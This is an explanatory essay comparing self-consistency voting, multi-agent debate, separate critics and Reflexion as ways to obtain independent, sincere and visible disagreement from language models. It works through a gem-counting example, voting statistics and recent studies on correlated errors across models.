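# Self-Consistency Sampling, Multi-Agent Debate, Separate Critics and Reflexion as Ways to Get Honest Disagreement from Language Models

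## Four ways to separate roles, and what honest disagreement requires

People increasingly rely on large language models for answers that are hard to check. The simplest safeguard is to ask the model whether its answer is right, but developers have also tried splitting the work up. In self-consistency, several copies of a model answer a question separately, and in multi-agent debate they argue about it. In an actor and critic arrangement, one copy reviews what another wrote. In Reflexion, a model that failed writes a lesson for its next attempt. Most research on these methods tests whether they produce more correct answers. The methods also affect whether a person can get a real second opinion from language models, one that differs when there is reason to differ and that reaches the person who asked.

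A problem from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how plain self-checking can fail. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. Suppose a model misreads "fewer" as "more" and writes down 210 rubies, 420 emeralds and 805 gems. The user then asks, in the same conversation, whether that is right. The model's context now contains both the question and its own worked solution, in which each line follows from the one before. 420 is twice 210, and the three quantities do add up to 805. Checking each line against the previous one will find no error, because the only mistake is the misreading of "fewer" in the first line.

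Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, describes the same pattern in code and documents, where a model reviewing its work in the session that produced it tends to approve it, perhaps with a remark on formatting. Song suspects that the earlier instructions and reasoning in the conversation anchor the later judgement. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, likewise found that models judge an action more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analysed Song's data and found no significant gain from reviewing in a fresh session over a single review in the original one.

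### Context, sample, temperature, agent

A model's *context* is everything it can read when it produces a reply: the instructions, the user's question, any documents, and whatever the model has already written in that conversation. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. Tokens are the units of text that models process, often a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives roughly 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. A new conversation starts with nothing from the old one unless the user or the software copies it in. Two contexts are *separate* when neither contains the other's text.

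The model gives every possible next token a probability. The software draws one, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. A finished answer is therefore one draw, or *sample*, from the many answers the model could have given. Asking the same question in a second, empty context produces another sample, which may differ in wording or substance.

*Temperature* sets how much chance enters the draw. If the model gives token *i* a score $z_i$, the probability of drawing it at temperature $T$ is

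$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has only two possible continuations when it has to interpret "fewer" in the gem sum, and at temperature 1 it subtracts with probability 80% and adds with probability 20%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are about 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 they are about 67% and 33%. A low temperature therefore makes repeated samples look alike, which is easy to mistake for certainty. As the temperature approaches zero, the model in theory always picks the likeliest token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still give different outputs at a setting of 0. Some newer models no longer let users control the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the parameters that the model now ignores, so anyone who wants several samples has to send the prompt several times and can't use temperature to adjust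 how much the answers vary.

In research on debate and review, an *agent* is one model instance with its own context and often an assigned role, such as "reviewer". Engineers frequently use the word more narrowly, for a model that uses tools in a loop. Three agents are very often one model running in three contexts, so they share the same training even though their contexts are separate.

### What crosses from one context to another

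All four methods start from separate contexts. They differ in which text they later pass between those contexts and in how they handle conflicting results. Debate has two rows because its two forms work quite differently.

| Method | What each context can see | What it produces | What settles differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | The question, and nothing from the other samples | Several answers, each with its own reasoning | A majority vote on the final answers |
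| Multi-agent debate | The question; from the second round on, also the other agents' latest answers | A fresh answer from every agent in every round | Usually a vote after the last round |
| Judged debate | Debaters: the question and all statements so far. Judge: the question and the statements, with less knowledge than the debaters | Arguments for opposing answers, then a ruling | The judge |
| Actor and critic | Actor: the task, and later the review. Critic: the finished work, sometimes the task, but not the actor's conversation | A piece of work and a written review of it | The actor revises, or a person decides |
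| Reflexion | The task, plus notes from earlier failed attempts | An attempt and, if it fails, a note on what went wrong | Feedback on each attempt, such as a test result |

The borders between these methods are a matter of convention. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 141 studies, count an arrangement as debate only if at least two AI agents discuss the same task and can put opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This definition excludes one-way feedback, such as a critic's review that gets no reply, and a single agent reflecting on its own work, as in Reflexion. The terms for how a debate reaches its final answer are even less settled. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds that most systems use a majority vote, a judge or consensus, but complains that it is sometimes unclear whether two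 papers mean the same thing by consensus and majority voting.

For the chest of gems problem, a self-consistency program puts the question into, say, five empty contexts. Suppose the answers are 595, 595, 805, 665 and 280. The 665 comes from doubling the diamonds instead of the rubies, and the 280 from reading "35 fewer rubies" as "35 rubies". The method returns 595, which has two votes out of five. "Majority" in this literature generally means the most votes, even when that is less than half. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) base the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, should reach the same final answer more often than mistaken ones do. The program compares only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them, and no sample can correct another.

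In a multi-agent debate, two agents might begin with 805 and 595. The program copies each solution into the other agent's context and asks for an updated answer. The agent that answered 805 now has the line 175 − 35 = 140 in its context and may redo its sum. The agent with the right answer may also switch to the wrong one. If the debate is held before a judge, one agent argues for 595 and the other for 805, and the first points to the word "fewer" in the question. The judge then has to read only that word correctly, without checking the rest of the sum, which is much of the idea's appeal for harder questions.

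A critic gets the solution that ends in 805 in a new context and is asked to look for errors. If it also gets the question, it can object that the chest has fewer rubies than diamonds. If it gets only the finished work, as in Song's version, and that work just lists 210 rubies and 420 emeralds, it can't catch the mistake, because the numbers are consistent with one another. Showing the critic the actor's reasoning may pass the actor's mistake on, but the critic needs the task to tell whether the work answers the right question.

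Reflexion needs a signal that 805 is wrong. The model then reads its failed attempt and the verdict, and writes itself a note, such as "work out which quantity is larger before adding or subtracting". The next attempt starts from the question and the note. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, keep only the last few notes, usually one to three, and repeat until an attempt passes. Depending on the task, their signal was a comparison with the known answer, a rule of thumb such as "the agent has repeated the same action too often", a language model's own judgement, or tests that the model wrote itself. A known answer or a real test provides *external feedback*, which is information about correctness that does not come from a model's opinion. A loop that relies on a model's verdicts on its own attempts lacks this feedback and can run into the same trouble as self-checking.

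The terms "actor" and "critic" have an older use in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. There, the actor chooses actions, and the critic learns to estimate how much reward to expect from a given situation or action. Training uses that estimate to adjust the actor. A critic that reviews a language model's work instead gives feedback in words, and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change.

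### Where the methods come from

Judged debate is the oldest of these methods as applied to modern AI, and it began as a proposal about honesty. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two agents would compete to convince a human judge, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. The later methods had more practical aims. Wang and colleagues published self-consistency in 2022 as a replacement for taking the single most likely continuation at every step. Multi-agent debate followed in 2023 as a way to improve reasoning and factual accuracy. Reflexion, published the same year, was meant to let agents learn from trial and error without retraining. The separate critic is harder to date because it copies code review and peer review, which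 are much older than language models.

### Four conditions

Getting honest disagreement is a different goal from getting the right answer more often. As a working definition, language models disagree honestly when they reach different verdicts independently, hold them sincerely, and change them only for reasons, and when the person who relies on the result can see that they differed. This definition gives us a way to compare the methods, but most of the research does not use it, and most studies measure only accuracy. Motger and colleagues note that most of the debate studies in their review use general-knowledge, mathematical or formal reasoning tasks, where correctness is easier to benchmark. Such a study can show that a method improves accuracy without testing any of the four conditions.

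Independence means that no verdict has influenced another. Separate contexts help because an agent can't copy what it can't see, but they don't guarantee independence. Samples from one model share their training and so may share their misreadings, in which case five votes for 805 are little more evidence than one. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) uses the term "artificial consensus" for agents converging on the same option despite having different values to represent, and names the shared underlying model as one cause.

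Here, a model's stated verdict counts as sincere if it matches the one the same model would give with no assigned side and no audience to agree with. This definition doesn't require the model to have beliefs. A devil's advocate fails this test by design, which may be fine as long as everybody knows the role was assigned. Motger and colleagues observe that assigned positions make disagreement explicit but can also impose a conflict that the task does not call for. Agents can also fail the test by agreeing only superficially. In some of the models that *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines, agents that gave in to a majority still carried in their internal states a premise of the answer they had dropped.

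The third condition, responsiveness to reasons, rules out both conformity and stubbornness. An agent meets it by moving to 595 because it has seen the subtraction. It fails if it moves only because two others said 595, and Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were rather "agreeable". It also fails if it sticks to 805 after somebody has pointed out the word "fewer". Self-consistency can't meet this condition, because no sample sees another. Debate can, but only by putting one agent's text into another's context, which makes the agents less independent. I don't think any arrangement escapes this tension entirely, but the order of events matters a good deal, because verdicts that a program collects before any exchange stay independent of it.

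Visibility means that whoever reads the final answer can see the disagreement behind it. A vote that returns only 595 hides that three of the five samples gave other answers. Summaries can also hide disagreement. Anthropic describes sub-agents that may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, which loses any doubt the summary leaves out. This hardly matters for a sum once the answer is right, but it matters more when there is no answer key. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that designers typically build multi-agent systems to suppress disagreement, and that on value-laden questions the disagreement may be a stable property of the case and worth reporting.

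A method can do well on accuracy and badly on these conditions in the same run. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with two agents solving the gem sum. In the first round, one agent gets 225 by trial and error and the other gets 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent recomputes the rubies as 175 − 35 = 140, but keeps part of its old formula for the emeralds and gets 560. In the last round it says it agrees with the second agent and answers 595. Accuracy has improved from one right answer out of two to two out of two, but the answers have become less independent. They look like two confirmations, though both rest on the second agent's calculation. The first agent at least showed a reason for its middle answer by redoing the subtraction, whereas its final reply gives only its agreement and no new working. A user who receives just the final answers sees 595 from both agents,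 and can't see the 225 or the 560 unless somebody saved the earlier rounds.

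## Self-consistency: sampling many answers and reading their agreement

Self-consistency avoids the problem the two debating agents had, because no sample reads another. But samples can still agree on a wrong answer, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this happens often, even in fairly strong models.

### From samples to a vote

The procedure that Wang and colleagues introduced has four steps:

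1. Write a prompt that gets the model to reason step by step and end with an answer in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 18".
2. Send the prompt several times, each time in a new context and at a temperature above zero, so that the samples can differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, if the samples end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the program returns

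$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the term after the sum is 1 if sample *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 if it didn't.

The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer while errors lead to different ones. In the gem problem, one sample may add up the three kinds of gem, and another may treat the rubies and emeralds together as three times the rubies and compute 175 + 3 × 140. Both get 595. In 2022, taking 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school word problems, and Wang and colleagues thought that five or ten samples would give most of the gain. But many samples can make the same error. If "fewer" is easy to misread in a particular sentence, most samples may give 805.

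The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows when a vote helps. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of them right, and each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, call these two conclusions the growing-reliability thesis and the infallibility thesis. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter does better than a larger group.

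Adding two voters to an existing group shows why. They can change the result only if it was decided by a single vote. In that case the other votes cancel out, leaving one deciding vote that is right with probability *p*. The two new voters turn a wrong result into a right one with probability $(1-p)p^2$, and a right one into a wrong one with probability $p(1-p)^2$. The difference is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive exactly when *p* is above one half.

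For five samples and two possible answers, the chance of a correct majority is

$$P_5(p) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With *p* = 0.6 this comes to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, so voting raises accuracy by 0.083. It lowers accuracy by the same amount when *p* = 0.4, to 0.317.

Samples from one model meet the theorem's independence condition for a given prompt, since each is a separate draw from the same probabilities. A misreading shared by many samples lowers *p* for that question but doesn't make the samples dependent on each other. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared real votes that had picked a wrong answer with a simulation that drew each vote independently from the model's distribution of answers to that question. For five models with downloadable weights, the simulation reproduced practically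 all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1 it reproduced between 59% and 93%, depending on the test, but those data came from many people using their own prompts, which may account for some of the remaining agreement.

So *p* describes a model on one question, and a good average can hide many questions on which *p* is low. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each question in half of a test and a 0.3 chance on each question in the other half. A single sample has an average accuracy of 0.6, so applying Condorcet's theorem to that average would predict that voting helps. But a vote over five samples raises accuracy on the easy half to 0.991 and lowers it on the hard half to 0.163, for an average of about 0.577. More samples would push the average down towards 0.5.

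With more than two possible answers, the accuracy of a vote also depends on how the errors are spread, because voting amplifies whichever answer is most common. Suppose each sample has a 0.4 chance of giving the right answer and a 0.2 chance of giving each of three wrong ones. A vote over five samples is then right about 51% of the time, if the program breaks ties at random. If a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.6, the vote is right about 32% of the time, as before.

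Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained up to 70 percentage points. The shares of questions made worse overstate the harm, because a model that is right about a third of the time will favour a wrong answer on most questions, and a user loses little when a 10% chance of a right answer drops to zero. But on such questions the vote also hides the few correct samples.

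### What agreement says about correctness

The share of samples that give the most common answer looks like a ready-made measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that this share closely tracked accuracy on school word problems, and they proposed using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. This would be valuable for honest disagreement, since a person who doesn't know the right answer could still see when a second opinion differs.

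Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the idea on 265,000 samples. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding then compared the agreement within each set of 50 with whether its most common answer was right, and found a real but weak relationship. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59 in the twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, where 0 means agreement is unrelated to correctness and 1 means it orders the cases perfectly.

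The largest model's answers agreed with each other most, but it gained least from that agreement. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of 0.8 or more in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, reached that level in 59% of cases, and 28% of those answers were wrong. These figures should be read with caution because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and some GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with a known version and again found more agreement among the larger model's answers at the same accuracy. GPT-4.1 is also old now. A much smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples on each of 48 questions, found an error rate of 36% at high agreement.

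Some of this agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. Ding took 48 of the GPQA questions, put the options in two new random orders, and drew 50 samples for each order. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 46% to 39%. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all the orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. With so few questions the size of the drop is uncertain, but evidently 50 samples can agree on a letter partly because of its position in the list. Shuffling the options for every sample would be a simple precaution, because a preference for a position would then spread the votes across different answers.

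Bahuguna tested agreement as a rule for when to vote. The program drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. This saved about a third of the samples and kept accuracy within 0.2 points of always voting over 64. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than in its low-agreement group. Ding also found that agreement is better for saving samples than for deciding which answers to trust. Stopping once a consensus formed cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without adding errors.

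Results with stronger models are better, but still not reassuring. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, many of them from professional exams. They varied each question in up to ten ways, for example by rewording it, translating it or reordering its options, and measured how consistent the answers stayed. About 6% of answers were wrong when consistency was at least 0.8, and about 34% were wrong when it was lower. Low consistency was therefore a useful warning, but high consistency was much weaker evidence that an answer was right, because the consistent group made up about 90% of all cases and still contained 60% of the errors.

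### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but noted that it could extend to free text, given a good way of telling whether two answers agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, supplied one. Their program samples several answers, puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, and computes the entropy over the groups:

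$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the combined probability of the answers in group *c*. This *semantic entropy* is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more meanings. Suppose a user asks where a scientist died, and the five sampled answers are "Paris", "in Paris", "the scientist died in Paris", "Rome" and "Lyon". Grouping them by meaning gives one group of three and two groups of one. If we use each group's share of the samples as its probability, the entropy is about 0.95. A program that compared the exact wording would count five different answers and get 1.61, the maximum for five samples.

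*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses semantic entropy to find what it calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It presents these as only a subset of models' false answers. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time has low semantic entropy, just like a model that knows the answer.

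The grouping can also be wrong. It may split one meaning into two groups, which exaggerates disagreement, or merge two meanings into one, which hides it. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human rater's. Three common methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match. That seems good enough for a rough warning, but anyone who wants to know exactly how the samples differ will still have to read them.

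*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the errors that this approach misses. It calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. The paper tests how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that semantic entropy is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

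Such a poor result follows almost directly from the definition, because a measure of disagreement can't pick out errors defined by agreement between samples. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. Detectors trained on the models' internal states did better than semantic entropy but also lost accuracy on self-consistent errors. Adding the internal states of a second model helped, since different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

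### Reasoning makes the wrong answers more alike

Tan and colleagues left open why a model repeats an error. This is hard to settle by comparing different models, because they differ in size, training data and much else. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning while using the same weights. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times in each mode. Including four other models tested for comparison, the study had 74,944 samples.

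Althoubi's main measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If a problem has *n* wrong samples, and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose eight samples of the gem problem contain the correct answer, 595, twice, along with 805 four times, 665 once and 280 once. Of the six wrong answers, only the 805s match one another, so the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. The vote returns 805. If the six wrong answers were all different, the index would be 0, and 595 would win with two votes. If all six were 805, the index would be 1.

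The table gives the average index for each of the ten comparisons. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open answers, while GPQA Diamond questions have four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
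| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. Althoubi repeated them using only problems that each mode got wrong at least twice, because the models make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and the remaining errors could come from harder problems, which may have more tempting wrong answers. One comparison had too few problems that met this condition, but the index was again higher with reasoning on in the other nine. A preference for certain option letters can't easily explain the difference either, because both modes use the same weights and see the same options.

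Several of the individual differences are too uncertain to be convincing on their own. The evidence is that they all point the same way, in two models from one family. With reasoning off, the two models still averaged between 1,100 and 1,700 tokens per answer, so they presumably did some reasoning in that mode too. The experiment therefore compares a long chain of reasoning with a much shorter one.

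If errors concentrate, voting should help less. On MATH-500, however, going from one sample to eight gave the four reasoning models in the study and the four others the same share of their possible improvement, a quarter. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they already got about 96% right with a single sample and had little left to gain.

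Althoubi explains this by two effects that nearly cancel out in average accuracy. The spread of the errors matters only on problems where fewer than half of the samples are right, because otherwise the right answer wins almost regardless. With reasoning on, the average share of such problems in the Qwen comparisons fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On the problems that remained, concentrated errors seem to have made it harder for a right minority to win. Among problems with at least one right sample but fewer than half, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, though this difference could well be chance because the reasoning models left so few of these problems. The effects don't cancel out for a person reading the samples, who has fewer errors to catch with reasoning on, but the remaining errors look more like a consensus.

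Althoubi also offers this as the reason agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiment. It can only be part of the reason, because neither of Bahuguna's models had a reasoning mode.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in the vote, using signals such as the probability of the answer tokens, the length of the reasoning or the model's own check of its answer. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the 8B model, a high probability for the answer tokens was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on.

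Bahuguna's measurements suggest why a dissenting sample is hard to spot from its confidence. When a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the model's most common answer, the model still typically gave the chosen letter at least 700 million times the probability of the next most likely letter. By the time a sample reaches its answer, its reasoning has already determined what that answer will be, so the model's doubt is visible only when we compare whole samples.

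### How much the strongest models still vary

Most of the models in these experiments are small or at least a year old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often one try is right, how often at least one of four tries is right, and how often all four are right.

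| Model | One try right | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random over all its tries, it would get all four right on only about 91.5% of the questions. It actually does so on 97.5%, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. A vote can't return an answer that no sample gave, and a vote over four tries could raise this model's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, still varies on almost a third of the questions, so a vote could change many more of its answers. Kelly and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so a model that fails a question every time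 may have given several different wrong answers, which would not be a wrong consensus in the sense of Tan and colleagues.

Changing the question a little revealed more than repeating it. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and GPT-6.2 Astra got all four variants right on all four tries in 92.4% of the groups. The average for the top five models was 85.8%. When one of the twelve best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one variant. This suggests asking the question in several forms as well as several times. That won't always work, since 77.7% of the high-consistency wrong answers to the financial questions of Zhang, Gondara and Novikova stayed exactly the same in all the variants. The easy questions are also an unusual sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some model had failed, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading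 pictures.

### A spread of answers without an exchange

Self-consistency can produce honest disagreement because the model generates each answer without seeing the others, so no answer is influenced by the majority. The model also isn't assigned a side to defend. The program already needs all the answers to count them, so showing the full tally takes almost no extra work. Whether the system should decline to answer when the samples differ is a separate decision.

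Self-consistency counts final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. Suppose the model misreads "35 fewer rubies" as "35 more" in seven samples and reads it correctly in the eighth, which contains the line 175 − 35 = 140. Showing the model that line would probably be enough to correct the other seven answers. But the program discards it with the rest of the reasoning and returns 805 by seven votes to one.

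## Whether different models make different mistakes

If samples from one model share its misreadings, asking several different models may help. Tan and colleagues found that their Llama model repeated fewer than a tenth of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. Comparisons of dozens or hundreds of models are less encouraging. They show that changing the model or the company often reduces shared errors, but usually by much less than the number of models on a panel suggests.

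### How many voters a panel is worth

*Error correlation* measures how far two models fail on the same questions. If the models are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both are wrong on a share *b* of the questions, it is

$$r = \frac{b - p_1 p_2}{s_1 s_2}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of model *i*'s errors, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0.

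Suppose two models each get 20% of the questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions, and the correlation between their errors, *r*, would be 0. If both are wrong on 10%, *r* is 0.375, and if they always fail together, *r* is 1.

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, turns this into an effective number of voters. The average of *N* equally correlated votes varies as much as the average of

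$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

independent ones. Nine judges with *r* = 0.4 are worth 9/4.2, or about 2.1 voters. Three agents with *r* = 0.9 are worth 3/2.8, or about 1.07, so the second and third add almost nothing. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which means that no number of judges with *r* = 0.4 is worth more than 2.5.

The correlation here runs across questions, so it is consistent with the earlier point that samples from one model are independent for a given question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, note that for samples of one model it depends only on how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question. The model that was right with probability 0.9 on half of a test and 0.3 on the other half has *r* = 0.375. Five of its samples are therefore equivalent to two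 independent voters, although no sample influences another. Mixing very easy and very hard questions in a test also raises *r* for almost any panel, so figures from different tests aren't strictly comparable.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent voters. Five judges were already worth 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

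Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error rates who erred independently at each level of difficulty. Their vote would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. I would not treat all of that gap as error, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the majority label is a weak standard for those pairs. But the judges shared at least one tendency, which was to label pairs as contradictions when most people saw none. This accounted for about half of the mistakes that all nine made.

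### The same wrong answer

Error correlation doesn't take into account what the wrong answers are. If one model answers 805 to the gem problem and another answers 665, they count as failing together, though their votes don't reinforce each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for picking at random among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

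Even unrelated models would agree more often than random picking predicts, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On HuggingFace, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared architecture with 7.6 points. Agreement was 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their joint errors, and a shared company added only 2 points, but two models one standard deviation above average agreed on about 74%. Choosing models from different companies can therefore reduce agreement on errors by less than choosing two strong models increases it.

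Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right. The measure, CAPA, compares their observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ of two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

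Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 85%. Independent models with that accuracy would agree on about 81%, so κ is only 0.20. If two models are each right on 60% and agree on 70%, κ is 0.49, because independent models would agree on only about 41%. The full version of κ also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

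Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Models used to judge other models' answers also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### Why a vote can lose to its best member

When models differ in ability, a majority vote can also score below the best of them, a weakness that is easy to confuse with correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Kohli's panel also failed to beat its best member on two further sets of language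 questions.

| Questions | Models | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's failure on correlated errors, and report that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That explains part of the failure, but the 15 models' scores also ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and every model had an equal vote, so the weaker models could outvote the best one even without unusual correlation. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75%, by almost ten points. That matters to a user who doesn't know in advance which model is best. In Kohli's tests, the best model was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the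 second.

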